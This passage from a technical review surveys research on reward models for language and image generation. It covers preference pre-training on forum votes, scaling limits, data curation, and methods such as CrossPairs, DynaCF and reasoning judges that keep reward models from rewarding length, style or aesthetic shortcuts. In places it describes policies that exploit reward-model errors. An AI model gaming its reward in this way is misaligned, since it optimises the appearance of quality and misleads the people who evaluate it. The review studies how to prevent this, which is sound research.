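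Their analysis of length is more informative. They split held-out forum pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the model correctly ranked 82% of the pairs won by the longer answer and only 57% of those won by the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. If the model had merely given less weight to length, it would have improved on the second group and got worse on the first. It seems instead to have become better at judging content, as the argument for more data predicts.

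Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation between the model's choices and length fell during training, though it remained higher than the correlation between people's choices and length. The model's correlation could fall even if it still rewarded padding as much as before, because a model that recognises more of the good short answers will choose the longer answer less often.

### Preference pre-training

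Few developers would train a reward model on forum votes alone. The more practical proposal is preference pre-training, in which the model learns first from a large, cheap dataset and then from a smaller, carefully labelled one. Wang and colleagues credit the idea to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues, which used forum data this way but did not study how the benefit grows with scale.

They fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on three existing datasets, with and without WorldPM as the starting point. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

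| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Chatbot Arena votes (PPE) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

Pre-training helped most with the smallest labelled dataset. In mathematics, a pre-trained model fine-tuned on 7,000 labelled pairs scored within about two points of a model trained on 800,000 labelled pairs without pre-training. Results on safety tests were mixed. Starting from a WorldPM checkpoint trained on 5 million pairs already brought substantial gains, and later checkpoints added to them most steadily on objective tests.

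These figures include a correction for style. Wang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the preferred answer from differences in reward, length, headings, lists and bold text, so it can offset a reward model's bias towards any of these style features. The effect of pre-training on shortcuts is easier to see without the correction. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 alone got 63.8% of the OffsetBias pairs right, and the correction raised this to 78.9%, so much of its failure came from style. With pre-training, the model got 82.4% right before any correction.

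Starting the reward model from WorldPM also improved the language model trained against it. The team tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model, whose score on their internal coding test rose from 56.6 without WorldPM to 64.5 with it. Its creative writing score rose from 73.5 to 78.1, and its score on open-ended questions from 70.3 to 71.4.

Reward models can also be pre-trained without human judgements. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes POLAR, a reward model first trained to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, then briefly trained on human rankings. POLAR scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer that the developer supplies. The 7-billion-parameter version predicted preferences more accurately than a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, by 5.8 percentage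 points on average. In smaller trial models, each doubling of the parameter count lowered the loss by about 3%.

When Dou and colleagues left out the pre-training but kept the reference answers, the average score of a policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 63.2 to 60.8, so the references do not explain the whole gain. Still, POLAR is first trained to recognise who wrote an answer, and authorship is one of the shortcuts that reward models learn without being trained to. This shortcut presumably does less harm when the model compares an answer with a good reference, but the method is then limited to prompts that have such a reference. *GRAM* (2025) also uses unlabelled data to make reward models less dependent on labelled preferences.

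### Do the subjective tests reward style?

Training WorldPM on 15 million preference pairs did not improve its predictions of what people prefer, which seems to count against the view that more data cures shortcuts. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the tests. WorldPM chooses the longer answer less often as training goes on, so it loses points on any test whose judges favour longer answers.

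Their evidence for this is sound but limited. On Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, the style correction makes a large difference, which grows with training. They also had WorldPM choose the best of 256 answers to each prompt and scored its choices on two benchmarks that use a language model as judge. The chosen answers got shorter with training. Scores on Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, rose until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is asked only for the best answer from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model scored highest after just 600,000 pairs.

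Some of the human votes are wrong. One Chatbot Arena user asked whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d. It does not, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The voter preferred an answer that claimed to prove the statement over one that gave this counterexample. WorldPM scored the false proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76, and the test counted this as an error.

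Style only partly explains the lack of improvement, though. After the style correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the Arena votes and HelpSteer2, but more training pairs did not reduce either model's loss. The HelpSteer2 result is the hardest to explain, because its annotators followed written guidelines, several of them rated each answer, and the correction barely changed the results. Wang and colleagues leave the question open, but suspect that forum users and the test annotators disagree about more than style. They concede that progress in subjective areas depends less on the amount of pre-training data than on better methods of annotation.

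### How quickly the returns diminish

WorldPM shows that loss can keep falling, but developers care more about how much better a policy becomes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on this from a simple model. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they reveal nothing about any other answer. If a fraction p of all answers is suitable for a given prompt, the policy's expected gain cannot exceed

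σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developer allows between the policy and its starting point. Aouad and colleagues also construct sets of comparisons that come within a constant factor of this limit.

When data is the limiting factor, the gain grows roughly as √(ln M). Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million multiplies the gain by about 1.4, and doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. K should also grow only as fast as ln M, because a policy that moves further than the data can support starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

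To test the formula, they used the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the gold judge, as a stand-in for true quality. The gold judge labelled up to 300,000 pairs, which they used to train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each trained model, they measured the largest improvement in the gold judge's score that best-of-N sampling produced on 128 new prompts. With the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this largest improvement, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

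They then made the labels noisy by drawing each one at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so that 33.6% of them differed from the gold judge's ranking. The theory predicts growth of the same form with noisy labels, though it may take more comparisons to show clearly. The results matched this prediction, with a somewhat looser fit of 95.1% for the smallest model.

This is encouraging for anyone worried about careless annotators, since random errors average out, but a shared preference for long answers does not. In these experiments, the chance of a wrong label depended only on how close the two gold rewards were, not on which answer was longer. Each larger dataset also added prompts of the same kind, with answers from the same policy and labels from the same judge. The experiments therefore measure the benefit of adding more of the same data, which shrinks quickly even when the labelling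 adds no bias.

### Quantity or a different mix?

WorldPM differs from ordinary preference datasets in more than size. People wrote the answers, experts often cast the votes, and the site's moderators remove thin replies. Wang and colleagues ran some smaller experiments, intended mainly to choose a data source, that help to separate these factors. They trained the same 7-billion model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Later they used 2 million StackExchange pairs, and they also tried removing the Quora pairs whose labels an existing reward model disagreed with. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

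| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Objective (PPE) | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, 800,000 | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit, 800,000 | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| StackExchange, 800,000 | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, 2 million | 63.1 | 63.2 | 75.6 | 85.9 | 74.0 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 76.1 | 85.4 | 74.4 |

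With equal amounts of data, StackExchange was about nine points better on average than either of the other forums. Using two and a half times as much StackExchange data added less than one point. Discarding part of the Quora data with a filter based on an existing reward model brought it level with StackExchange, although the filter also passed on some of what that model had learned. The subject of the questions hardly mattered, since pairs from the mathematics board alone did about as well as pairs from the whole site.

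These results suggest that the forums differ mainly in how reliable their votes are, and don't show that a better balance of long and short winners explains the difference. In the StackExchange data that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time. If WorldPM's pairs are similar, the longer answer lost in about 6 million of them. But the much smaller WebGPT dataset was even better balanced, and the reward model trained on it still relied heavily on length. Balance evidently isn't enough when there are few pairs or the labels are unreliable, so the quantity of data probably contributed to WorldPM's results.

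Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, separated quantity from quality on a larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public sources and trained scalar reward models of up to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million that survived curation. Their results are probably the best evidence that data alone can overcome a shortcut. In the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the better style, the new 8-billion-parameter model got 86.5% of pairs right. An earlier model by the same team, built on the same language model, got 49.3%. The new model averaged 92.8% over the whole benchmark, compared with 83.9% for a reasoning judge four times its size. Model size also mattered, since the 1-billion-parameter version trained on the same data got only 57.8% of the hard pairs right.

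In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than the one trained on the small starting set. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also combined the popular public preference datasets without curation. The resulting model averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the model trained on the best single dataset.

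To curate the data, annotators first checked labels using search engines, language models and written criteria for each pair. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the checked ones as examples. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full procedure raised it by 3.2. After eight rounds, the model scored 83.0 when trained on data that people had helped to curate, including pairs whose labels the team had reversed. It scored 74.2 when the data was filtered automatically without human guidance, and 72.2 with the original labels.

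Curation also changed which pairs went into training. After each round, Liu and colleagues tested the current reward model on the human-checked pairs and searched the pool for new pairs similar to those it ranked wrongly or with less confidence. Each pair it ranked wrongly added up to eight new ones. Each pair it ranked correctly with probability p added 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a pair at p = 0.9 added only one. This procedure deliberately collects more of the exceptions, which a larger random sample would include only in proportion to how often they occur. The experiments do not separate the effects of this selection, the corrected labels and the 26 million pairs on the final model's resistance to style.

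## The view that the choice of comparisons matters more than their number

The Skywork-Reward-V2 team both added comparisons and chose which ones to add, by searching for pairs like those their model ranked wrongly. Some researchers think the choice matters more than the number. They argue that the two outputs in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference explains the preference, and more pairs of the same kind repeat that ambiguity.

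These researchers propose two remedies. One is a controlled contrast, a pair of outputs that differ in only one respect. The other is a training objective that gives the reward model less credit for whatever the shortcut can explain. Neither requires the reward model to write out its reasoning.

### Judging answers about images without the images

A reward model that grades answers to questions about a picture should need the picture. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models do by removing the pictures. They trained scalar reward models, built on InternVL2-8B, on three datasets that other teams had made in different ways. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V labelled the preferences. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers. In POVID, the developers created the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones.

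The table gives accuracy in per cent on held-out pairs from the dataset that each model was trained on:

| Images available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| In training only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Never | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

A model trained and tested without images scored only 1.2 points lower on average than one trained and tested with them. Hiding the images at test time from a model trained with them lowered its score by 2.8 points, so that model had also learned to rely mostly on the text.

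Length explains little of this. The preferred answer was longer in 31.5% of POVID's pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's, but the text-only models stayed accurate on test pairs that Li and colleagues had balanced for length. The details inserted in POVID often had nothing to do with the question, and a model can learn to give irrelevant details lower scores regardless of whether they are true.

These habits did not transfer to other datasets. When Li and colleagues tested each model trained with images on the other two datasets, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The POVID model, perfect on its own test set, got 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. On unfamiliar datasets, the models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that a text-only model ranked wrongly than on pairs it ranked correctly. Some of that gap would exist without any shortcut, since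 both models will get difficult or mislabelled pairs wrong, but a gap this large is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

More data of the same kind hardly helped. With 3,000 VLFeedback questions, the reward model averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, and with 79,000 it averaged 79.3%. A model trained on 16,000 POVID questions reached only 53.9%. Size evidently doesn't explain VLFeedback's advantage, but the datasets differ in several other ways, so these results don't show which property does.

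### Giving more weight to pairs that text cannot explain

Li and colleagues' remedy keeps the data and changes how much each pair counts. They train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with the images and one without. If L is the Bradley–Terry loss of the copy with images on a given pair, and L_text is the loss of the text-only copy, the pair gets the weight

w = L_text / (L + L_text).

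Suppose the text-only copy gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the copy with images gives it 0.90. The losses are 0.05 and 0.11, and the weight is 0.33. In another pair, the text-only copy gives the correct label only 0.20, while the copy with images gives it 0.70. The losses are 1.61 and 0.36, and the weight is 0.82. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in which the image makes a difference. A wrong label usually produces similar losses in both copies, which gives the pair a weight near 0.5. The method therefore puts less emphasis on annotation errors than a rule that simply favoured difficult pairs would. Developers discard the text-only copy after training, so the finished reward model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

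Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The worked example predicts this trade-off. Smaller models with two and four billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points respectively on unfamiliar data.

The reweighted models also chose better answers. Li and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o graded the picks on three benchmarks. The ordinary reward model's picks were worse than InternVL2-8B's unselected answers in three of the nine combinations of training set and benchmark, while the reweighted model's picks beat those answers in all nine.

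### What preference training does to visual understanding

A reward model for image generation has to judge whether the picture matches the prompt and whether it looks good, and the second is easier to learn. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately. To measure visual understanding, they showed a reward model one image with two captions, one correct and one wrong, and checked which caption got the higher reward. Because the image is the same in both cases, how good it looks cannot affect the result.

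They applied this test to HPSv3, a widely used reward model that its developers had trained on over a million preference pairs, and to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model from which they had built it. To get a score from the base model, Su and colleagues asked it whether the picture was a good image of the prompt and took the probability it gave to "Yes". The figures are accuracies in per cent:

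| Test | Base model | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageRewardDB) | 56.6 | 66.8 |
| Composition (Winoground) | 83.4 | 66.9 |
| Swapped attributes (SugarCrepe) | 95.7 | 72.1 |
| Position (WhatsUp) | 97.0 | 85.9 |
| Counting (CountBench) | 85.9 | 87.2 |

Preference training raised accuracy on human preferences by 10.2 points but lowered it by more than that on most tests of whether the model can tell what is in the picture. Each Winoground test has two captions with the same elements in different arrangements, so a model has to work out which element is acting on which. HPSv3 got a third of these wrong. As a consequence, a generator that Su and colleagues trained against HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when asked for a flat vector logo on a white one.

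Su and colleagues found the same loss in models they trained themselves. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on about 120,000 ordinary preference pairs cut its average visual understanding score from 85.4% to 78.4%. Another small model, SmolVLM2, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%.

They first tried to prevent the damage without changing the data. Training fewer layers, or updating only a small number of parameters, preserved slightly more understanding but fitted the preferences less well. Averaging the trained model's weights with the base model's did not help either.

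Tuning the probability of "Yes" directly worked better than adding a new output layer. It preserved most of the model's visual understanding but lowered preference accuracy by about 2 points. The loss formula may partly explain the drop. Su and colleagues put the difference between two probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss, and because that difference cannot exceed 1, the model can never predict a preference with more than 73% confidence, however clear the case. The result also matters for the debate about reasoning, because keeping the language model's own output format was enough to protect much of its knowledge without the model writing any reasons.

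### Pairs that share an image and differ in the prompt

Su and colleagues' main proposal is a new kind of preference pair called a CrossPair. It has one image and two prompts, rather than the usual one prompt and two images, and the prompt that correctly describes the image counts as the preferred one.

To see why this removes aesthetic cues, split the reward for an image v and a prompt c into two parts:

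r(v, c) = a(v) + m(v, c).

Here a(v) is the image's average reward over all prompts, which captures how good it looks regardless of what anyone asked for, and m(v, c) is the remainder, which depends on the match between image and prompt. For an ordinary pair, the difference in reward that enters the Bradley–Terry loss is

[a(v1) − a(v2)] + [m(v1, c) − m(v2, c)],

and a model can lower its loss by enlarging the first bracket alone. For a CrossPair, the difference is

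m(v, c1) − m(v, c2).

The a(v) terms cancel, and the model can only lower its loss by telling which prompt fits.

CrossPairs are cheap because datasets of questions about images already contain the answers. Su and colleagues took five such datasets and made wrong captions by swapping the colours of two objects, reversing "left" and "right", or changing a count by one. This gave 37,444 CrossPairs, which they mixed with the 119,765 ordinary pairs. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

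| Model | Human preferences | Visual understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2B before preference training | 55.3 | 85.4 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 66.3 | 78.4 |
| Ordinary pairs, visual data as questions and answers | 65.2 | 82.2 |
| Ordinary pairs and CrossPairs | 66.3 | 85.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 |

CrossPairs restored almost all of the lost understanding without lowering preference accuracy. The model trained on the same visual data in question-and-answer form recovered 3.8 of the 6.9 points, so putting the data into pairs recovered the other 3.1. But on one test of spatial relations, the model with CrossPairs scored 74.5%, below the 78.9% of the model without them.

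Holding the image fixed could create a new shortcut. In a CrossPair, the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt does not cancel out, so a model might learn what wrong captions tend to sound like, much as Li and colleagues' models learned what false answers sound like. The tests of visual understanding would not necessarily expose this, because they are built in the same way. Su and colleagues therefore also used MJ-Bench, in which people judged which of two generated images fits a single prompt better. Judging the caption alone cannot help there, because both images share it. Adding CrossPairs raised accuracy on MJ-Bench from 62.4% to 68.0%, with gains even on prompts about actions, which none of the altered captions had targeted.

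The better reward model led to better images on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether generated images contain the right objects, colours, positions and numbers. Su and colleagues' reward model beat the others by an average of 4.0% in best-of-N selection and 5.5% in reinforcement learning. Its lead over HPSv3 in selection was smaller. Choosing from 50 images, it reached 64.5% with the generator SD-Turbo, against 62.4% for HPSv3, and 78.1% with FLUX.1-Schnell, against 75.5%. HPSv3 had about six times as many preference pairs and a much larger base model. Su and colleagues don't present this as a controlled comparison, since the two models differ in too many other ways.

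In a controlled comparison, their own reward model trained without CrossPairs was only marginally worse at selecting images than the one trained with CrossPairs. The gap was much larger when the models were used for reinforcement learning. Without CrossPairs, the GenEval score of the generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, fell from about 46% to about 39% over training, whereas with CrossPairs it rose to 61.5%. Reinforcement learning can move the generator towards whatever the reward model overrates, while selection is limited to images the generator already makes.

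### Penalising cues that the designer has listed

Text-only comparisons have no image to hide or hold fixed, so researchers have tried to discourage shortcuts through the loss. Ye and colleagues start with a list of features to discount. A program measures each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o scores qualities such as flattery from 0 to 10. Their method, PRISM (unrelated to the dataset of the same name), then changes the Bradley–Terry loss in two ways.

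One change concerns single pairs. A kernel function K gives a value near 1 when two answers are alike in the listed features and near 0 when they are very different. The loss for a pair becomes

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − λK).

A pair matched on length and flattery now needs a larger lead in reward to reach the same loss, so it influences training more. However, Ye and colleagues never set λ above 0.1, which increases any pair's influence by about 10% at most. They also penalise the squared correlation between the reward and every listed feature within each batch of training answers, and this penalty probably has the larger effect.

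On RewardBench, their eight-billion-parameter model scored 87.8, compared with 84.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. Its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. However, the penalty would also distort a reward model that gives a point for every correct fact, since those scores can correlate with length too. The penalised features also include GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness, which many people would regard as part of quality.

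*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) penalises reliance on a cue instead of correlation with it. Before training, a set of rules produces altered versions of each preferred answer, for example without headings, repeated sentences or confident phrases. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the altered versions. If the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one changes a lot or disappears, the model was relying on presentation, and the pair gets less weight. With the paper's settings, a pair whose lead falls from 2.0 to 1.4 without the formatting has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.4. The minimum weight is 0.1.

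They tested this on two Qwen3 models trained on HelpSteer3. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the four-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the eight-billion-parameter one. Training took about 12% more compute.

Liu, Miao and colleagues raised the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score from 69.0 to 73.1 by measuring sensitivity throughout training, but the score fell to 66.4 when they measured it only once, before training. An untrained reward model has not yet acquired its shortcuts, so its sensitivity is a poor guide to which pairs will later encourage them. This is evidence against filtering a dataset for suspicious-looking pairs only once, before training.

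These gains are modest next to those from curated data. On the same hard part of RM-Bench, Ye and colleagues' model scored 46.9%, while Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the same Llama model, scored 86.5%. A better loss function can only keep the shortcut from overriding what the model already knows about content, not supply knowledge that the training pairs never taught.

### Strengthening content instead

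Other methods try to make the reward model rely more on content without naming the shortcuts. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reason that a relevant answer reveals what the question was, whereas padding and flattery could accompany any question. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the answer. The reconstruction error is low when the answer is on topic.

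To learn to ignore style, the decoder was trained on four answers to each prompt, written by different sources and sharing mostly their subject. It then had to distinguish preferred answers from rewrites that were longer or more flattering. A decoder trained on 20,000 prompts with four answers each was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for one trained on 80,000 prompts with a single answer each. Both were trained on 80,000 answers in total, so the advantage came from how the answers were grouped.

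The error then enters the reward model's loss:

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + k(s_w − s_l)).

If the preferred answer is more on topic, s_w is lower than s_l, and the model has to learn a wider gap between the two rewards. At the optimum, the reward equals the reward from ordinary training minus k times the error, which is in effect a bonus for relevance. On RewardBench, a nine-billion-parameter model improved from 83.2% to 86.8%. When Lu and colleagues compared longer and shorter rewrites with the same content, the ordinary model favoured one length about three quarters of the time, while the new one chose each almost equally often. The new model also preferred an on-topic answer to one that drifted in 64.2% of cases, up from 50.0%.

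Relevance is an imperfect measure of quality. A false answer can be on topic, and the decoder did no better than chance at separating preferred answers from rejected ones (48.7%). A refusal to help with a harmful request looks off topic, and accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even though Lu and colleagues had switched the bonus off for extreme cases.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies a related approach inside the network. It divides the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only the first. The second part is meant for attributes such as length. A second output layer is trained to predict the reward from this part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail, so that information relevant to the reward stays out of it.

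Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) also use controlled contrasts in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, called Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities of a good answer to a given question, such as accuracy or clarity. The model then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse in one of these respects. The original and the rewrite form a new preference pair.

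Rewriting an answer rarely changes only one thing, since a clearer answer is often longer too. Srivastava and colleagues therefore pair the original answer and its rewrite with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so a reward model has no good reason to prefer the longer one. The loss for a tie is the average of the two Bradley–Terry losses, one for each possible winner. It is 0.69 if the rewards are equal and 1.13 if the longer answer's reward is higher by 2.

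This teaches the model to ignore length when both answers are off topic. A flexible network could learn that and still reward length when the answers are relevant, but the evidence suggests that the lesson carries over at least in part. Srivastava and colleagues tested their models on reWordBench, which changes the presentation of prompts and answers through paraphrases, odd punctuation or irrelevant code. When an open model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the examples, accuracy on reWordBench rose from 60.0% to 67.9%, although none of these changes appeared in training. RRM, an earlier method that also uses tie labels, reached 64.7%. Every version of Crome with ties did better than the version that used only the improved and worsened answers. On RewardBench, the accuracy of a scalar model with nine billion parameters rose from 79.1% to 85.5%, though RRM did better on the hard chat questions in half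 of the settings tested.

Liu, Miao and colleagues got worse results when they trained on their altered answers as extra pairs, but those pairs carry less information than Srivastava and colleagues' rewrites. Removing the headings from a preferred answer doesn't change the content or the label, while the rewrites change the quality, so the model can learn from them what makes an answer better.

### Must the designer know the shortcut in advance?

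The usual objection to all these methods is that they only work against shortcuts that somebody has already thought of. It has a sound basis, because labels alone cannot separate a shortcut from quality when the two always go together. The missing information has to come from the designer or from another model. The methods differ in how specific it must be:

| Method | What the designer supplies | What training works out |
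|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | A list of cues and a way to measure each | How to score answers without correlating with them |
| DynaCF | Rules for removing length, formatting, verbosity and tone | Which pairs rely on these cues, and when |
| Li and colleagues | The input that the shortcut uses (text) | Any pattern in that input, named or not |
| CrossPairs | The cue to hold fixed (the image's looks) and captions known to be wrong | How to match images and prompts |
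| Lu and colleagues | The assumption that shortcuts don't depend on the prompt | Which answers are on topic |
| Crome | A language model that can say what quality is | Resistance to cues nobody listed |

The objection applies fully to Ye and colleagues' method. The method could also strengthen one bias by removing another, as happened in *Reward Bias Substitution*, where removing a preference for length strengthened a preference for confidence.

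DynaCF detects shortcut reliance during training, but only for four kinds of cue that Liu, Miao and colleagues chose by hand. If a reward model learned to recognise which chatbot had written an answer, removing headings and filler would reveal that only by accident. DynaCF also alters only the preferred answer, so a cue that makes rejected answers look bad can go unnoticed.

Li and colleagues have a better reply. They did not have to specify the irrelevant description in POVID for their text-only copy to detect it, and the copy would have detected any other textual pattern that predicted the label. They only had to know that the text alone should not be enough to predict the label. That requirement makes the method hard to transfer. For other shortcuts, Li and colleagues suggest training the second copy on whatever carries the suspected cue, such as an image's background, but the designer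 must then suspect a particular cue first. In a text-only reward model, one could hide the question and keep the answer, but a copy that judged a mathematical solution correctly without the question would not necessarily be using a shortcut.

Crome comes closest to meeting the objection, since its gains on reWordBench came from changes it was not trained on. It requires a description of quality instead of a list of shortcuts. The description is often easier to provide, but it comes from a language model with its own biases. If that model treats a confident tone as part of clarity, its "improved" answers will be more confident, and their labels will train the reward model to prefer confidence. Labelling answers as ties under unrelated questions may not correct this, because those ties apply only where neither answer is relevant. Training on more forum votes, as in WorldPM, avoids this particular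 risk because it needs neither a list of cues nor a definition of quality.

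## The view that reasoning before the verdict makes judgement less superficial

Controlled contrasts and corrected losses change how a reward model is trained, but the model still judges in a single step. Supporters of reasoning judges want the model to work through the content in writing before giving a verdict, which they hope will make the verdict depend less on length or layout.

### From written verdicts to written reasoning

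Researchers were already asking chatbots to compare answers and explain their choices in 2023, and in 2024 several teams began training reward models to do this. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of these models, Generative Verifiers, judged answers by next-word prediction. This allowed it to reason in text before its verdict, and allowed developers to take a majority vote over several attempts.

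CLoud, another 2024 design, wrote a critique and then computed a numerical score. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it on a 27-billion-parameter model and sampled it repeatedly. The critiques varied a lot but the scores hardly did, which suggests that the score depended little on what the critique said.

Chen and colleagues think early reasoning judges often did worse than scalar models because they learned from unstructured reasoning written by ordinary chat models. RM-R1 follows a more structured procedure, which it learns in two stages.

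### How a reasoning judge works

RM-R1 receives a prompt, two answers and a set of instructions, and writes its judgement in four steps:

1. It decides whether the task is mainly reasoning (mathematics, code or anything that takes several steps of inference) or chat.
2. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself. For a chat task, it lists criteria that suit the question, gives each a weight and justifies the choice.
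3. It compares the answers with its own solution or with the criteria, quoting or summarising the relevant passages.
4. It names the better answer.

Suppose the prompt asks how many pens there are in 12 boxes of 15. One answer is just 180, while the other has headings, a neat explanation and a total of 170. A judge that has already written down 180 only has to compare two numbers to find the mistake.

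Chen and colleagues illustrate the chat procedure with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without a teacher's reasoning gave most weight to relevance and preferred a bare list of eleven symptoms. RM-R1 gave most weight to accuracy and preferred an answer that explained seven, partly because the list included vision loss, which it called untypical. Its verdict matched the label, but prioritising accuracy did not make its own facts accurate. Its objection to vision loss is shaky, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and the answer it preferred left out swelling of the hands and feet, a well-known early sign that the list included.

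### Why writing might weaken a shortcut

One argument is that reasoning makes better use of what a language model learned in pretraining. The model learned arithmetic, programming and medicine from ordinary text, and it learned to express that knowledge in writing. A scalar reward model has to use the same knowledge through a new output layer, and the Bradley–Terry loss only trains it to use as much as it needs to predict the labels.

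Another argument is that writing out a judgement gives a model many more steps in which to check an answer. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many operations in sequence before it produces a score, and checking a long calculation may take more. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back and continue from there. A scalar model that cannot finish the check has to rely on cues it can detect in fewer steps, and length is one of the easiest.

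Both arguments predict that the model will judge content correctly more often, but as the length-and-content example showed, that alone does not reduce the weight it gives to length. A judge can also reward length indirectly by adopting criteria such as "comprehensive" or "well organised". *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 introduction to the field, calls written reasoning "an interface, not a guarantee of reasoning".

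### Learning from a teacher's reasoning

Most preference datasets contain labels without the reasoning behind them, so developers often get the reasoning from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge about 8,700 pairs, roughly 12% of their training data. About a quarter of its judgements were wrong, mostly on the harder chat questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 each wrong judgement with the correct label and had it write a corrected version. The smaller model then learned to reproduce the judgements word by word, including the final verdict.

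Telling the teacher the correct label is risky because the teacher no longer has to work it out. When Liu, Wang and colleagues gave their own model the label as a hint, it sometimes took a shortcut in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Their judge averaged 68.8 across several benchmarks after this first stage, which used both hinted and unhinted judgements. Leaving out the hinted judgements lowered the average to 68.0, and leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it to 67.4.

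### Rewarding correct verdicts

A model that only imitates its teacher may copy the teacher's phrasing without learning to judge well. Developers therefore add a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the judge is the policy being trained. In RM-R1, a judgement receives a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each preference pair, the judge writes a group of judgements (seven in RM-R1), and the algorithm compares each one's reward with the average of the group. The advantage of judgement i, with reward r_i, is

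A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

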